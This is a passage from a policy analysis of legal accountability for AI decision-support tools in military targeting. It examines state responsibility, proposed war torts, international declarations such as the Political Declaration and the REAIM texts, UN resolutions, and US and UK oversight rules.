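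The International Law Commission's commentary sets a higher standard than the text of Article 16, because it also requires the assisting state to have intended to facilitate the wrongful act. An ally that keeps sending targets because nine in ten are right intends its partner to hit those nine, not to bomb a family by mistake. On this reading, Article 16 rarely covers merely careless help.

The same requirement weakens Zigane's argument that American aid to Israel seems to meet the conditions of Article 16. Zigane reasons that American officials learned of Israeli violations from UN reports and that the aid helps Israel conduct its military operations. The reports make it hard for the officials to claim ignorance, but a government can intend to support a campaign without intending to support the unlawful attacks within it. Zigane would therefore need more evidence of what the United States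 meant its aid to do.

The duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law may demand more of allies. Boutin notes that it can apply to what a state should have known, and Coco and Dias extend it to foreign forces over which a state has reasonable influence. An ally could meet this duty by disclosing the tool's error rate, asking how the army checks nominations, and cutting off the data if the answers are poor. Boutin also argues that the Arms Trade Treaty covers AI that can be used in weapons systems. Before exporting such AI, the treaty's members would then have to assess whether the buyer might use it for serious violations.

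If both states are responsible, the victims' government may pursue either or both, but cannot recover more than the total damage. A state that only assisted is liable to the extent that its help contributed to the wrongful act. It need not compensate for the attack itself if the attack would clearly have happened anyway. These shares are hard to work out when bad data from one state and poor checking by another together caused six deaths. *State Responsibility*, a textbook, refers readers to guiding principles on shared responsibility by the international lawyer André Nollkaemper and colleagues.

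### War torts

If the army's mistake was honest and reasonable, and the lenient view of distinction is correct, the state owes the family's relatives nothing. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" to fill such gaps. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer pays damages, and domestic law sometimes requires payment even if nobody was careless.

Autonomous weapons can do terrible harm without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. In a 2016 article, Crootof proposed that states should be liable for serious violations of humanitarian law caused by these weapons, even if no individual was guilty of a crime. This version would not help the relatives if the attack violated no rule. In 2022 Crootof extended the proposal to civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict.

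Under the wider proposal, the relatives would have to show only who bombed the house and what they had lost, not what the commander believed or why the software failed. This would help them greatly because the state holds the evidence on those questions and often keeps it secret. The army would also have a financial reason to improve a tool that already met the legal minimum. A rich state might treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians, so the existing prohibitions and criminal penalties would have to remain in force.

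States have accepted liability without fault before. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if no one was negligent. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, crashed in Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed the cost of finding and removing the debris, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim, but only ex gratia, meaning without admitting that it was legally liable.

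The main obstacle to war torts is that states would have to agree to them. Boutin makes the same point about strict liability for military AI, which existing law does not impose. Satellites rarely hit anyone, but a single war can kill tens of thousands of civilians, and the states that carry out the most air strikes would expect to pay the most. Governments that could not agree to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons are unlikely to accept open-ended liability for lawful attacks. A state could start with a more modest promise of fixed payments for civilians killed in its own AI-assisted strikes, without requiring their relatives to prove fault.

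## What states have promised since 2023

Since 2023, dozens of states have promised to use military AI responsibly, and most of these promises cover decision-support tools as well as weapons. None of the main international texts is legally binding, so a state that ignores one owes nothing extra to the victims of a mistaken strike. Defence ministries can still write the promises into their own rules, and parliaments, allies and journalists can ask whether the ministries follow them.

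### "Appropriate care"

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023 at a summit in The Hague. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023, and DefenseScoop reported close to 60 in October 2024. The endorsing states agreed that states should take ten measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI.

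Steene and Jenks (2023), in their commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the declaration's ten measures apply to decision-support systems at every level, "from the battlefield to the boardroom", and even to payroll software. The wording is general partly because the same measures have to suit both software that pays soldiers and software that nominates targets. One of the two, a Pentagon adviser, helped draft the declaration, and the other is a US Army legal adviser.

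Under paragraph E, states should ensure that "relevant personnel exercise appropriate care" in developing, deploying and using military AI. Steene and Jenks write that different people will be relevant at each stage, and that in armed conflict appropriate care includes following the law. For the earlier stages, they cite a 2022 Pentagon strategy that describes care as considering and reducing AI risks from the start of a project, while developing AI "at the pace the Department needs".

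The phrase suits decision support in that it covers the developer and the official who deploys a tool as well as the officer who approves a strike. It also makes the state responsible for ensuring that they all take care. But the standard is so vague that a government that gives analysts three minutes for each nominated target could argue that this was appropriate for the pace it needed.

Steene and Jenks recommend reading the measures together, which makes the phrase "appropriate care" more specific. An analyst cannot take appropriate care with a tool that nobody has tested or explained. Under paragraph G, states should train people who use a tool or approve its use to understand its limitations and resist automation bias. Under paragraph I, states should test each tool rigorously throughout its life, and Steene and Jenks add that the testing should be stricter where failures would be worse.

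Paragraph H may be the most demanding, because it calls for "explicit, well-defined uses". Steene and Jenks reason that a tool with a loosely defined use is harder to test and more likely to produce unintended results. According to a July letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about its recent AI contracts except that they permit all "lawful operational use" on classified systems. Such contracts are compatible with paragraph H if the Pentagon defines a narrower use each time it deploys a model, for example summarising intelligence reports inside Maven, and tests the model for that use. Otherwise, testers have no definite use to test for.

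Outsiders have little means of finding out how states carry out these measures. Under paragraph F, a state's "relevant defense personnel" should be able to audit how developers built a tool, but Steene and Jenks stress that this does not include anyone outside that state's defence establishment. The endorsing states also promised to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate.

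### The REAIM summits

The Hague summit was the first in a series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which governments attend along with companies, researchers and campaigners. It produced a separate document, the Call to Action, which 58 states endorsed. The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced the Blueprint for Action, which 63 states endorsed.

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 states attending, 35 signed its declaration during the summit, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report published by Dawn. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), an undated list on the Spanish Foreign Ministry's website, has 45 names, including Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine but not the United States, China, Russia or Israel. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, notes that this was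 the first REAIM outcome that neither the United States nor China supported, and that it is unclear whether there will be another summit.

REAIM (2026) is more specific about decision support than the Declaration. Its paragraph 12 covers the subject and begins with the principle that such systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". It makes the appropriate level of human involvement depend on the task, the tool, the risks and "human factors such as training and fatigue". Including fatigue is sensible, given that tired operators in the undersea experiment became more confident in their false alarms.

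Several of the practical recommendations would help a user decide whether to rely on a tool. Operators and their superiors should have structured training on a system before using it in operations. Testers should link each system to the specific uses they have validated it for. States should keep audit trails throughout a system's life and have a way to report incidents. With these steps in place, the analyst in the port example would have known whether anyone had tested the software on warehouses in a crowded city.

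The text's verbs vary in strength, however. It invites states to "maintain" audit trails and "conduct" legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare, but only to "consider" risk assessments and clear processes for investigations. This makes it weaker on investigations, which matter most to victims' families. It also leaves open whether a target-nomination tool needs a legal review.

Neither the Declaration nor the REAIM text would clearly have obliged anyone to correct the database entry for the school in Minab. The Declaration's paragraph on data sources covers the data developers use to build a tool. The REAIM paragraph on data is mainly about protecting it from theft and tampering. The Minab entry was out of date, so a promise to recheck target data before an attack would have been more useful there than most of the promises about AI.

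### The Global Commission's advice

In 2023 the Dutch foreign ministry set up a Global Commission of independent experts to develop the ideas of the first summit. Its members included Jeroen van den Hoven, one of the philosophers who proposed the tracing condition. Vincent Boulanin served on its advisory group. The commission, GC REAIM, published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. The report is non-binding advice, and at A Coruña states only took note of it.

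The commission's central idea is "responsibility by design", meaning that legal and ethical requirements should shape a system from the start of development, as well as the organisations that use it. It recommends national policies that guarantee human responsibility and rest on training and rigorous testing. It also wants a permanent international dialogue and a network of experts to help states that lack their own. It wants states to make only one rule legally binding, which is that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

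One of its guiding principles requires engineers to design systems so that "ultimate responsibility for all critical decisions remains with human operators". Taken alone, this could justify blaming an officer who had 20 seconds to check a name. But another principle requires institutions to use training and design to help the people involved make informed decisions. Holding operators responsible is fair only if they have that support, so a state that adopts the first principle should have to show that it has met the second. The 2026 REAIM text avoids the problem by making states as well as individuals accountable for both actions and omissions throughout a system's life.

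### Resolutions and a meeting in Geneva

South Korea and the Netherlands have led a parallel effort at the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on such matters are recommendations. The first, resolution 79/239 of December 2024, led to the UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, which summarised governments' views and listed existing and proposed rules. The preamble in *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* mentions the need for "appropriate safeguards", including measures on human judgment and control over the use of force, but does not specify what those measures should be.

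The Assembly adopted the second, resolution 80/58, on 1 December 2025, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as voting against, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia as abstaining. The two states whose targeting tools have drawn the most criticism were among those voting against. Supporting the resolution would have committed them to little. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, its operative paragraphs set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva and a factual summary for the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

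The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that many participants feared that faster decisions would leave less time for informed judgment and cause more civilian deaths. Participants discussed options including a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and information sharing. They reached no consensus, and Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measure. Most agreed that further talks would be useful.

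Two non-governmental groups, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, made the clearest demand for new rules when they proposed a moratorium. Russia has argued in the weapons convention talks that existing law is enough. The American-led Declaration also relies on existing law; Steene and Jenks emphasise that it adds no legal obligations. South Korea took a middle position in Geneva, where its ambassador asked states to spend the following months considering next steps for the Assembly.

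On 30 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee adopted a third resolution on military AI with the support of 171 states (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). It provides for a modest step, a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. The full Assembly votes separately on resolutions the committee approves.

A continuing dialogue could become the separate process for decision-support tools that Blanchard and Bruun asked states to consider. It has an advantage over the weapons convention because the Assembly can decide by majority, so no single state can block it, but a majority cannot bind the states that vote no. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), an analysis from a Geneva research centre, describes a chance to bring scattered initiatives into one forum, but predicts difficulty because the great powers are reluctant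 to make rules together.

### American rules and American bills

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes an "AI-first" approach to warfare that the military has applied from Venezuela to Iran. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office is the main body governing the technology. A Just Security article found no Pentagon programme to develop AI tools that would reduce civilian harm or help forces comply with the law. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon's inspector general described the department's older civilian-protection efforts as largely "inactive".

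Directive 3000.09 applies mainly to weapons, so it may not cover a program that only nominates targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," according to the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ. His answer does not cover how those people check a tool's output. In June the Pentagon was revising its AI directives, and Hegseth had not answered Senator Ruben Gallego's question about what was changing, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

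Congress may fill part of the gap through the annual defence bill. The House version would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force. The revised directive would have to cover testing, training, audits and human intervention. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a Hudson Institute analyst called this a "big change".

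Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) examines both versions as they stood in July. The Senate version is more detailed and covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It would sort systems into two tiers by risk, each with a required level of human judgment. The military would have to review a system's design, test it in realistic conditions, update its legal review and record failures in a repository. It would also have to train staff to question and override a tool's output.

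The Senate's version also requires "ultimate human responsibility", which includes the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate "the use of force by the system". This wording suits an autonomous weapon better than a decision-support tool, which uses no force itself. An officer who can reject a nominated target may seem to meet the requirement, even with no time to read the file. According to Just Security, the proposals do not settle how much time, information and independence operators need, and they largely leave out the earlier work of developing and nominating targets. The proposals also do not limit the pace of operations. In Iran, American and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in 40 days, an average of 425 a day.

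A bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin would let the defense secretary waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if, among other conditions, they made no more errors than trained people doing similar work. An early version of Maven would have failed such a test. It correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and in snow Maven's rate fell to 30 per cent. A similar test could be useful for decision-support tools, but it would be better to compare analysts who use the tool with analysts who work without it. Even a tool that misses many tanks could help analysts who check its results and keep looking, and a more accurate tool could do harm if it led them to stop searching for themselves.

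The House and Senate usually agree on a compromise bill and vote on it in December or January, so either version may lose provisions. Even if the stronger provisions survive, Congress will have to find out whether the Pentagon follows them. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. On 2 November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn's *Questions for Congress* (2026) proposed questions for defence officials about AI targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

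Such questions work best when they require figures or documents. Even if each decision takes 20 seconds, Hegseth can truthfully reply that people make the decisions. He would find it harder to give a reassuring general answer if a committee asked how many nominations analysts rejected on the first day of the Iran war, how long the median review took, and how many targets were based on images more than a year old.

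### Britain's faster targeting

By endorsing the 2026 REAIM text, Britain made promises about testing, training and audit trails that the United States declined to make at A Coruña. Britain must also carry out legal reviews of new weapons because it is a party to Additional Protocol I. The Ministry of Defence's AI rules, published in 2024 as JSP 936, make a designated senior officer in each main defence organisation responsible for overseeing the risks.

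Britain's Digital Targeting Web and ASGARD prototype are both meant to speed up targeting. Whether that is dangerous depends on which part of the work becomes faster. Suppose staff spend two and a half hours moving files between incompatible systems and half an hour checking the target. Software that cuts the file transfers to five minutes saves most of the time without shortening the check. But if the Ministry of Defence wants the whole process to take five minutes, staff will have to skip most of the checking. Before the Digital Targeting Web enters service, the ministry could reassure critics by setting a minimum time for checking planned targets, with an exception for urgent defence.

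It would also need to learn from mistakes. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, even good audit trails cannot show which of a tool's recommendations were wrong.

### Who can check?

The table sets the texts against Boulanin and Lewis's three objects of reliance. The American bill is the Senate's version of July 2026.

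| Text | The tool | Other people's conduct | State policies and processes | Who can check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Rigorous testing for defined uses, with no maximum error rate | Training against automation bias; "appropriate care" left undefined | Legal reviews and senior oversight, in general terms | The state's own defence staff |
| GC REAIM, 2025 | Rigorous testing throughout the tool's life | Continuous training and support for informed decisions | National policies that guarantee human responsibility | Nobody, since it is only advice |
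| UN resolutions 79/239 and 80/58 | Concern about bias, but no test | Human judgment and control, with no detail | "Appropriate safeguards" and further talks | Anyone, but only as to whether the talks took place |
| REAIM, 2026 | Testing tied to particular uses | Training before operations; fatigue counts, but no minimum time for checks | Audit trails and legal reviews; weaker wording on investigations | Nobody has a mandate; states may share information |
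| US Senate bill | Realistic testing before fielding | Training to question and override outputs | Two risk tiers, updated legal reviews, a record of failures | Congress, if the Pentagon gives it the records |

The international texts cover all three objects of reliance at least in outline, but none gives an outside body the power to inspect a tool or its records. Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this information secret, since an enemy who knew how a tool recognises rocket stores could disguise them. However, a parliamentary committee or national auditor with security clearance could examine the records without publishing them.

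Inspection alone may not be enough. Government auditors had criticised the Pentagon's target database years before the Minab strike, and it still contained the wrong entry. Auditors' warnings would have more effect if the law gave the military a deadline for correcting serious faults and barred it from using the affected data for new strikes until it had corrected them.
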